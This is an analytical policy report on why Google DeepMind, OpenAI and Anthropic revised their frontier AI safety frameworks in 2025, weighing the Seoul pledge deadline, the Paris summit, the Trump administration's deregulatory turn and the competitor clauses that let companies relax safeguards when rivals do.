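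So seven of the thirteen original signatories that lacked a framework had published one by March 2025. The number then stopped growing. More than a year after the summit, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI on a later version of Anthropic's policy, still put the total at twelve companies, including Anthropic. If companies had been adopting frameworks at their own pace, a few more would probably have published one after the deadline. The plateau fits a deadline well, though it could also mean that every company willing to write a framework had already done so.

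The deadline did less to make the frameworks alike. Cohere wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code. xAI based its draft largely on benchmark scores. The fourth Seoul commitment covers halting both deployment and development. According to METR's comparison, eight of the twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development, but only six had both. Those six were from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

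The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen companies in a "Seoul Commitment Tracker". According to its 19 February press release, which appears in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one campaigning organisation's reading of the pledge, but METR's list also leaves six of the sixteen without a full framework.

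### Did existing frameworks have to be rewritten?

On a plain reading of the pledge, a company that had already published a framework on severe risks had met the deadline nine months early. OpenAI took this view on the day of the announcement, when it described the pledge as one to publish frameworks "like the Preparedness Framework" it had adopted the year before.

On a stricter reading of the pledge, a company whose existing framework left out one of the eight commitments might have needed a new version by February, because the framework was supposed to show how the company met them. Google DeepMind had such a gap, because the third commitment covers security for model weights and its framework didn't match security levels to thresholds until version 2.0.

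But Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have revised its framework mainly to comply with the Seoul text. The fourth Seoul commitment is explicit about halting work, yet Google DeepMind weakened its rule on this and included a competitor clause, an exception the Seoul text does not contain. A footnote to version 2.0 also omits the Seoul commitments from its list of documents that informed the framework, though it includes a British government paper on emerging safety processes and the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI.

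The only passage in the Seoul pledge that dealt directly with changes of approach required companies to explain their reasons publicly. Google DeepMind and OpenAI fell short of this because they gave reasons for most of what they added, but not for several of the promises they relaxed.

### Google DeepMind and the week before a summit

Of the four revisions, Google DeepMind's best fits the timing of the Paris summit. The company published version 2.0 six days before the summit opened, and it had published version 1.0 four days before the Seoul summit. In announcing version 2.0, it called the Seoul commitments an important step towards a collective effort on safety and said it hoped the new version would contribute to that effort.

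This could be a coincidence. Google DeepMind had planned since May 2024 to have its first framework in operation by early 2025, and a week chosen at random from the first quarter would have about a one in thirteen chance of being the week before the summit. Two such matches are less likely to happen by chance. But two dates are weak evidence of a pattern, and many other events would have looked just as significant if a framework had come out shortly before them.

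The reasons Google DeepMind gave do not show whether the Paris summit set the date of its revision. It did not mention Paris in its announcement. Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that the computation newer models use while answering was giving them a different type of capability. He added that AI agents would soon use more tools and take on more tasks, so tests and safeguards had to evolve. This is a reason to rewrite a framework from early 2024, but it would have applied equally well in January or March.

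Google also announced the framework in a company-wide post, *Responsible AI*, together with its responsible AI report for 2024 and a change to its AI Principles. The framework may have come out when the rest of the package was ready, or Google may equally have timed the whole package for the Paris summit.

The Paris summit was probably more an opportunity for Google DeepMind than a deadline. The company already had a framework, so nothing was overdue, but a new version would get more attention when ministers and journalists were about to spend a week discussing AI. The summit could have moved the publication date by a few weeks, but it cannot explain why Google DeepMind had a major revision ready.

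### OpenAI brought a progress report

On 7 February, OpenAI published two documents for the summit, neither of which was a new framework. The longer one, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), presented OpenAI's December 2023 framework as its way of managing severe risks and reported that a revision was in progress. OpenAI planned to publish the revision "later this year", with refined risk thresholds and safeguards.

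In the shorter document, a blog post, OpenAI (2025) linked that revision to the Seoul commitments, specifically the requirement that companies continuously review their internal accountability and governance. This is the strongest evidence that the pledge influenced OpenAI's revision. However, the requirement sets no date for a review. It also matches the announced changes only loosely, because it concerns who is responsible for safety inside the company, while better thresholds and safeguards come under the fifth commitment. OpenAI may have used terms that suited the summit to describe work it would have done anyway.

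OpenAI also does not appear to have aimed for February and run late. It expressed no regret about the timing, and its promise allowed it to publish any time up to December. If the summit affected the date, it may have delayed the revision slightly, since OpenAI said it looked forward to incorporating insights from Paris before finishing. But OpenAI did not mention the summit in the four reasons it gave in April for updating the framework.

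OpenAI's February report to the summit gave little idea of how different the next version of its framework would be. The report still listed persuasion among OpenAI's risks and described its old risk scores, and nine weeks later OpenAI had dropped both. Either it made these decisions late, or it had already made them and chose not to announce them in Paris.

### Anthropic had already revised its policy

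Anthropic's main revision, version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in October 2024, almost five months after the Seoul summit and four months before Paris. An archived edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, its public account of its safety practices, lists the policy among the measures that met the company's Seoul commitments. That edition was last updated on 19 November 2024, so Anthropic had nothing left to publish for the deadline.

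Anthropic produced a statement for the Paris summit by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he thanked the French government but called for greater urgency on several subjects, including the risks of AI. Euronews (2025) reported that he called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The summit deadline does not explain the dates of the two minor updates, versions 2.1 and 2.2, which took effect seven and thirteen weeks after the summit. A company that wanted to present a new version in Paris would have had little reason to delay a small update by seven weeks, and one that had missed the deadline would have had little need for a second version in May to change a footnote.

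### From a safety summit to an investment summit

When the companies signed the pledge in Seoul, they could expect the French summit to continue the work on severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and aimed to have proposals before the summit. Shared official thresholds would have given every company a reason to rewrite its framework at about the same time. But in early 2025 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were still setting their own thresholds, and those for AI research differed widely.

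France emphasized competition and economic growth at the summit, which DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), written on the second day, describes as a significant change from the earlier focus on safety. In his speech, President Emmanuel Macron presented AI as a force for progress and promised heavy French investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an account by the American think tank CSIS. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the final declaration, which it considered too vague. The United States and Britain did not sign, for their own reasons.

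In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of "AI safety" centred on existential threats, but they too called the meeting a missed opportunity, in their case for global governance of AI.

OpenAI adjusted to the new agenda. Its blog post covered economic growth, its French business customers and a series of events on the economics of AI before its safety commitments.

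The pledge had never been legally binding, so the new agenda changed only the pressure to keep it. At a summit about safety, governments might have asked awkward questions of a company that arrived without the framework it had promised them. That was less likely in Paris, where most of the attention was on investment, and the penalty for missing the deadline seems to have been bad publicity. Companies still took the pledge seriously enough to sign it and finish their first frameworks in the days before the summit, and OpenAI published a detailed account of its progress.

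That remaining pressure fell mostly on companies without a framework. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the summit's new agenda removed what little reason they might have had to rush a revision by February. They might have done so if the summit had still been about safety, but nothing in their documents suggests that they had planned to.

The pledge may also have influenced the later revisions indirectly. It helped produce a batch of new frameworks within a few weeks, and OpenAI cited the growing number of frontier developers and other companies' experience when it revised its own framework in April. But OpenAI had announced its revision by 7 February, before some of the new frameworks were out, so those later ones cannot have prompted it.

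The summit can therefore help explain only one of the four dates, Google DeepMind's, and more as an occasion for the revision than as an obligation to make it. The other three revisions, a major one by OpenAI and two minor ones by Anthropic, all came within 44 days in the spring, and the Seoul deadline does not explain why they fell so close together.

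## Did the political turn away from AI regulation shape the revisions?

The second Trump administration made it easier for AI companies to relax voluntary promises, and some of the changes companies made in early 2025 suited its priorities. Google gave political reasons for rewriting its AI Principles, in which it had promised not to build weapons. None of the three companies gave such reasons for revising its safety framework. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is the revision most likely to have had a political motive, but OpenAI gave a different reason, which some evidence supports.

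### The political record from January to June 2025

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's 2023 order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. The revocation was one of many in a longer order, where the legal database CounselStack lists it as item (ggg).

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which was specifically about AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. The White House budget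 office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and officials had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI Action Plan.

The order applies mainly to the government, not private companies, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order does not mention safety frameworks and contains no requests for developers to change anything. However, it gave developers a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. The companies submitted recommendations for the Action Plan in March, and officials were still working on the plan when OpenAI and Anthropic published their revisions.

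On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (recording in Shivaram, 2025, NPR). His subject was "AI opportunity". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry and asked for a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*). He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (CBS News, *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*). His audience included world leaders and technology executives (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*).

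The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's final statement, but for different reasons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, describes the dispute in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He cites a Times report that the Americans had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. They still didn't sign, and many people suspected that the statement's language on diversity was part of the reason. Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a RUSI commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, suggests that the British refusal could show a willingness to defend earlier work on AI safety.

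Also in February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, after the last of the four revisions, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers kept working with both institutes after the names changed. In August 2025, Anthropic listed them, under their new names, among the outside organisations that had tested its models.

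| Date in 2025 | Political event | Company document |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 | |
| 4 February | | Google DeepMind's FSF 2.0; Google's new AI Principles |
| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris; the United States and Britain decline to sign | |
| February | Britain renames its institute | |
| March | Companies send in recommendations for the AI Action Plan | Anthropic's website change comes to light; RSP 2.1 takes effect on 31 March |
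| 15 April | | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 |
| 14 May | | Anthropic's RSP 2.2 takes effect |
| June | The United States renames its institute | |

### Pressure from Europe and California

Regulation could come from Europe as well as from the federal government. Experts there were drafting a Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Campos and Touzet found that the first drafts made "promising advances" towards sound risk management for frontier AI. A company that wanted to sell its models in Europe therefore had a reason to keep a framework that European regulators would take seriously.

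In early 2025, California's legislature was considering its own AI bills. One of them, SB 53, later became law, and Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for it. Companies could not know at the time which bills would pass, but it would have been rash to assume that regulation was no longer a threat anywhere.

These pressures may have partly offset the change in Washington. They also make a political explanation harder to test, since a company could have tightened its framework because of Brussels or Sacramento and loosened it because of Washington. However, Vance's complaint about foreign governments gave American companies some hope that the administration would help them resist European rules.

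### How politics could affect a voluntary promise

A company may make a voluntary promise to persuade a government not to legislate, or to influence a law that is coming. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, explains that leading AI companies said they intended to keep the promises they made to Biden's White House in 2023 until regulations covering the same issues came into force. If a company no longer expects such regulations, it has less to gain from a demanding promise. It also risks less by weakening one, because officials are less likely to object or to cite the change as a reason for a new law.

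A government can also reward companies for adopting its priorities. The Trump administration was rewriting its rules for buying AI and planning a national strategy. Developers therefore had commercial and political reasons to emphasise innovation and national security, and to say less about subjects that the administration associated with ideological bias.

But the threat of regulation may never have done much to make the companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well their public actions matched the 2023 promises, using evidence from before the end of 2024, when Biden was still president. The average score was 54%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

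OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Anthropic and Google each scored at least 60%. These scores may be too low, because the study gave no credit for work that a company kept secret, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance and there was no penalty for falling short, so any promise that a company loosened in 2025 was one the government had not been enforcing.

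Wang and colleagues point out that Trump's revocation of Biden's order also left the 2023 promises in place. No legal duty to have a framework had disappeared, so if politics changed the frameworks, it must have done so through what companies expected to gain or lose. The clearest signs of political influence would be changes that suited the administration and that the companies' other reasons cannot easily explain.

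### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it stopped testing models before release for abilities that Goldman and Kahn say could help swing elections or produce highly effective propaganda.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its listed risks might have pleased the administration. Work on political manipulation can involve judging which messages are misleading, and a government opposed to "engineered social agendas" might regard that as policing speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation. The timing also fits a political explanation, since OpenAI still listed persuasion in its 7 February report for the Paris summit and dropped it in the nine weeks after Vance's speech.

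OpenAI's explanation is that the Preparedness Framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It says many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It points to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its work on standards that show where content came from. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI's terms of service would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and the company would look for violations after release.

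OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails, but severity is the most likely, because OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. Propaganda could contribute to mass casualties, for example by helping to start a war, but it would be hard to show how much of the harm an AI model caused.

Persuasion is also hard to evaluate before release, according to an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn. He called it more ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks, and thought it reasonable to deal with the risk through terms of service.

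These arguments explain why OpenAI might track persuasion less closely than biological weapons, but not why it also left persuasion out of the new Research Categories. If persuasion was too hard to measure, OpenAI could have put it there, as it did with nuclear weapons. It would then have promised to develop better tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, but the framework no longer requires it to.

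OpenAI identifies one outside influence on the five criteria, saying in a footnote that Meta's "recent Frontier AI Framework" partly informed them. This acknowledgment is better evidence of influence than the coincidence with Vance's speech. Meta's influence may also explain why persuasion was still on the list in February, if OpenAI settled on the criteria only after reading Meta's framework.

Some of OpenAI's other decisions also fit poorly with a wish to please the Trump administration. In explaining why it dropped persuasion, OpenAI says it is working with legislators to support state laws in Florida and California on the origin of AI content, even though the administration wanted less regulation. The California bill it links to dates from the 2023–24 legislative session, before Trump returned to office. OpenAI also removed the thresholds for nuclear and radiological risk, although national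 security was one of the administration's stated priorities.

The critics whom Goldman and Kahn quote on persuasion didn't blame the administration either. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics specialist at several research organisations, saw the change as an example of the technology industry's hubris and argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children and people in authoritarian states. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or for its own rules on how people use its products.

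European drafters had made a similar change. By mid-April, the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice no longer required developers to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made considering this risk voluntary. Goldman and Kahn report that this worried some members of the European Parliament. The draft weakens the case that OpenAI was responding mainly to Trump, because drafters under a different government had also given this risk less priority. They may have found the same problems with measuring it, or industry may have lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. The draft could also have affected OpenAI directly by removing a possible legal reason to keep testing.

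OpenAI may have had a political motive for removing persuasion from its framework, but the decision can be explained without one. The company wanted a shorter list of risks that it could measure and tie to severe harm, and persuasion was an obvious candidate for removal. The political turn away from AI regulation may have made that decision easier, especially the choice not to keep persuasion even as a subject for research.

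### Google dropped its weapons pledge on the same day

On 4 February, the day Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework, Google also deleted a list of prohibited uses from its AI Principles. It had adopted the principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense that it then chose not to renew, as the American privacy group EPIC recounts in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025).

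Screenshots seen by Bloomberg confirm that Google deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. The passage covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google had also promised not to develop AI whose main purpose was surveillance (Human Rights Watch, 2025, *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*). When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent the blog post announcing the new principles.

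In that post, Google gives openly political reasons. It refers to a global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and says that democracies should lead. It wants companies and governments that share democratic values to create AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". Trump's order of 23 January had also named economic competitiveness and national security as goals. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since both are common themes in American technology policy, and Google also mentions equality, human rights and international law. But the post shows that Google was willing to cite geopolitics to justify a change.

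Google announced the new safety framework in the same post and gave no such reasons for it. If Google had revised the framework to suit the administration, it could have cited national security there too, as it did for the principles a few paragraphs later.

The two documents also deal with different problems. The weapons pledge limited what Google itself would build and sell, including to armed forces, while the safety framework is mainly about misaligned models and misuse by other people. A company can decide to work for the military and still worry about terrorists making biological weapons.

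The timing of Google's change to its AI principles invited suspicion. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP in Fortune, noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration. Google could have deleted a list of banned uses in two weeks, but it is much less likely to have written a new safety framework in that time.

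The administration may still have affected how Google presented the framework. By publishing it with the new principles, Google could show that it took safety seriously on the day it gave up a well-known ethical promise. No direct evidence shows that Google planned this, and the company may have just grouped related announcements.

### Anthropic's missing commitments

In early March, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its Transparency Hub. These included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He said Anthropic still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination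 From Website* (2025).

Clark's reply confirmed that the text was gone but did not explain why. Politics is a possible explanation, since several technology companies had removed language about diversity from their websites after Trump's election, but Anthropic's other actions make it less likely. The company left up its promises on AI-generated sexual abuse images, which the White House had also obtained under Biden, in 2024. A company trying to erase its links with the previous administration would probably have removed those too, and it would have had little reason to reaffirm the 2023 promises, as Clark publicly did within days.

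The episode has little to do with Anthropic's safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. If Anthropic had wanted to use the political change to reduce its obligations under the framework, it could easily have started with the fixed testing interval, but the March version kept it.

### Drafting times and changes before the election

Google DeepMind published its revision 15 days after Trump took office, and OpenAI announced three days later that it was working on one. The companies may have begun preparing for a new government when Trump won the election in November. But Google DeepMind had said in May 2024 which issues later versions should address, so it had planned a revision months before the election.

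The political events of January and February probably came too late to make OpenAI start its revision, but they could have affected particular passages. OpenAI released version 2 more than nine weeks after its February announcement, which was enough time to remove a category or soften a promise.

Many of the changes would not have helped a company win favour with a deregulatory government. The administration had not asked Google DeepMind to use safety cases more widely or OpenAI to protect against misaligned models, and some of this work would add to the companies' costs. A company could combine such measures with politically useful concessions, but the changes show that politics was not the main influence on the frameworks as a whole.

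The best evidence that companies would have loosened their frameworks without Trump is version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. It took effect on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the election, when Biden's AI order was still in force. It already contained several changes of the kind that Google DeepMind and OpenAI made in 2025, such as a looser testing schedule. Anthropic could have been hedging against a Trump victory, but a company concerned mainly with the election result would have done better to wait three weeks for it.

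Politics more plausibly influenced how companies made some of these changes than why they made them. A company may have good technical reasons to drop a fixed testing interval, but it still has to decide whether to replace that interval with something equally easy to check. In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had less reason to fear that the US government would object if they didn't.

### What officials and insiders said

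No official or company insider has said on record that the administration asked for changes to a safety framework, or that a company made them to please it. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of December 2025, Trump says that he revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". This describes government policy and does not show that companies had to change their own rules.

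OpenAI says in its framework that it incorporates feedback from the US government "where appropriate" when deciding which risks to track, along with "relevant legal and policy mandates". It also lists academics, independent experts and industry bodies as sources of feedback. OpenAI does not say what feedback the government gave or which decisions it affected, so this shows only that officials had an opportunity to influence the choice of risks.

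Ó hÉigeartaigh saw first-hand how the political change affected the Paris summit. He says participants had to present company safety frameworks at hastily organised sessions in hotels, away from the main venue, and admits he had underestimated how quickly political priorities would shift. He describes the summit as a way of "adapting to post-election political realities". His account supports the idea that companies faced less government scrutiny of their frameworks, but it describes how governments and organisers behaved, and the companies had mostly written their documents by then.

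Clearer evidence of official pressure on an AI company comes from later in the year. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. He was responding to an essay in which Clark called on AI companies to be open about the technology and its dangers.

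Days later, Amodei published a long reply. He stressed that Anthropic agreed with the administration on "key areas of AI policy" and had publicly praised some of Trump's executive orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). So the administration was willing to attack a company for its views on safety, and the company felt it needed to show it was cooperative. But the dispute was about public statements and regulation, and it came five months after the last of the four revisions.

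In April 2025, critics of OpenAI's revision focused more on competition from its rivals than on the White House. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed its decisions.

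## Did competition between developers shape the revisions?

Marcus's charge is easier to check than the political explanation, because all three frameworks mention other developers. By April 2025, each had a competitor clause, under which the company's safeguards could be loosened depending on what other developers did. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs in the 2025 revisions. Anthropic already had one in October 2024, three months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that unsettled the American AI industry. Competition probably explains some of the new wording, but it is a poor explanation for the timing of the revisions.

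### What the three clauses allow

On the first page of version 2.0, Google DeepMind says that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" and argues that some safeguards do much less for society unless all the relevant developers apply them, so it presents those safeguards as recommendations to the industry. It does not say which organisations it means, how many would have to decline to adopt similar protocols, or how much it could weaken its own protections in response. The argument concerns only some safeguards, but the exception covers all the protocols in the framework, including tests for dangerous capabilities, which are useful whatever other companies do.

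OpenAI's framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds when other models already exist. If another developer's model reaches a High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only in the same risk area. For example, another developer's release of a hacking model without such safeguards would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

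Under its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer's unprotected model poses a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small by comparison. This clause is in a footnote to the rule that Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, which suggests that the board would have to approve such a decision.

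| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| What may change | Whether the company adopts the protocols in its framework | The level of safeguards in that risk area | The safeguards required at a threshold |
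| Conditions | None in the clause itself | Overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer | Anthropic invests significantly in making the case for US regulation |
| Duty to disclose | None in the clause itself | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information showing that OpenAI is still more protective | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own |
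| First appeared | February 2025 | April 2025 | October 2024 |

OpenAI sets the strictest conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It can do so only in response to something that has already happened, whereas Anthropic can do so when a rival is merely "on track" to pass a threshold. Anthropic also sets no minimum for its own safeguards, so it could in theory lower them to the rival's level. However, it must lobby for regulation if it relaxes its safeguards, which neither of the other companies promises to do.

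The requirement to confirm what a rival has done may be hard to meet. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but competitors can see little of a company's security and internal monitoring.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The conditions of the competitor clause do not apply to this step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a dangerous model is already available elsewhere, without OpenAI having to announce an exception. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal such a decision.

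### Anthropic reversed its position before 2025

Anthropic's first policy ruled out an argument that the company later adopted. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined its safety levels by how much risk a model adds to a baseline. It said a model might later need fewer protections if, for example, defences against biological attack improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that a catastrophic risk from other models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose such a risk.

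Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have justified an exception. Before loosening its rules, Anthropic would consult governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

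The broader clause appeared thirteen months later, in version 2.0, with the same wording as in the May 2025 version. The policy's changelog, which Anthropic says covers only the most notable changes, omits the new footnote and gives no reason for the reversal. Competition may have been the reason, since Anthropic had strong rivals in 2024 too, but DeepSeek's model and everything else that happened in 2025 came too late to explain the change.

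Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's clauses were new in 2025. The main text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) says the company must balance reducing risks against "fostering access and innovation", but does not make the company's safeguards depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's first framework had no competitor clause either, and its limit on the risk of a deployed model applied regardless of what other companies did. In the 2025 change log, OpenAI describes the new section as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". That is only partly accurate, because the first framework compared models with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines but did not treat rivals' models as a reason to accept weaker safeguards.

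Some of the companies' other concessions to commercial needs are older than the 2025 revisions. In its first framework, OpenAI already told the Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures as "non-disruptive as possible", and it repeated this almost word for word in version 2. Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised to choose, among temporary safeguards that are safe enough, those that change its customers' experience least. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, but version 2.2 mentions only procedures for a pause and a plan to "set expectations" with people inside the company.

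One change in 2025 did remove an explicit check on commercial pressure. In its first framework, OpenAI said that safety drills should test its emergency responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Version 2 gives the drills less priority. OpenAI says it prefers to test its safeguards continuously, but those tests would not show whether managers would delay a profitable release in an emergency.

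The companies may also have borrowed the idea of a competitor clause from one another. Google DeepMind lists Anthropic's policy among the documents that informed version 2.0 of its framework. OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and links to version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy. Neither company names Anthropic as the source of its clause, and the three texts differ enough that direct copying is unlikely. But once one respected competitor had such a clause, the others could more easily add their own.

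### The marginal-risk argument

The case for a competitor clause depends on how one measures the extra harm a company causes by lowering its safeguards. Suppose rivals' models cause an expected 10 units of harm a year and one careful company's models cause 0.1. If that company lowers its safeguards and its models then cause 1 unit, the total expected harm rises by about 9%, from 10.1 to 11.

If the rivals are careful too and cause only 0.1 units, the same step by the company raises the total from 0.2 to 1.1, more than five times as much. The company adds 0.9 units of harm in both cases, although the percentage increase is much larger when everyone else is careful. The additional victims are no better off when other companies have already harmed more people.

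The percentage becomes even more misleading if several companies reason this way. If ten developers each cause 0.1 units of harm, the total is 1. If loosening safeguards raises a developer's harm to 1 unit, the first to do so raises the total by 90%, the second by 47%, the fifth by 20% and the last by only 10%. Each company after the first can say that its decision made less difference than the one before, but together they have increased the harm tenfold.

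The argument is stronger if the harms overlap. Someone who can't get help with a weapon from one model may turn to a rival's unprotected model. If all the harm in the first example comes from people who can get the same help elsewhere, the careful company could drop its safeguards and the total harm would stay close to 10. Some of those people would switch to its model, but they would do no more damage than before. The safeguards would then cost money and inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

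The harms from different companies' models are unlikely to overlap completely, though. If the careful company has the better model, dropping its safeguards gives attackers capabilities they could not get before. Overlap is also a weak reason to reduce protection against misaligned models, because one company's model can escape human control even if another's already has.

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase could refer to the absolute increase or the percentage increase. If it means the absolute increase, OpenAI can use the clause only when the harms largely overlap. A percentage test allows OpenAI to add more harm when its rivals behave worse. Anthropic's description of its own contribution as "small" is ambiguous in the same way.

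*Responsible Scaling*, an analysis of company policies by the think tank IAPS, recommends defining limits more clearly, as an absolute amount of risk above a stated baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI. A company could not relax such a limit just because its competitors had become more dangerous.

The companies already use fixed baselines for many of their capability thresholds. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares the help its models give with weapons to the online resources available in 2023. For mass-casualty weapons, Google DeepMind's baseline is what people could do without generative AI, and for major cyberattacks it is the AI technology available in 2024. Under these definitions, a competitor's new model does not affect whether a company's own model counts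 as dangerous. The competitor clauses let the company take competitors into account at the next step, when it decides how well to protect its model.

### A race to the bottom, or a problem of collective action?

Critics argue that such clauses encourage a race to the bottom, in which each company uses the others' carelessness to justify its own. After OpenAI published its revision, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that the race was speeding up. Anthropic had warned of a race to the bottom in 2023, when it excluded other companies' models from its baseline.

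OpenAI also cites avoiding a "race to the bottom" as its reason for promising to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The promise prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to or below the level of the rival whose behaviour triggered the clause. But it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer that has a sufficiently capable model. If that developer has no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still be more protective. The only real limit would then be the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

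The best defence of competitor clauses is that safety is a collective-action problem. Everyone benefits if developers prevent a catastrophe, but each developer pays for its own safeguards, so each has an incentive to leave the expense to others. A company that adopts safeguards alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to less careful rivals. If it falls far enough behind, it can no longer influence how the most powerful models are built, and its safeguards may not make the world any safer.

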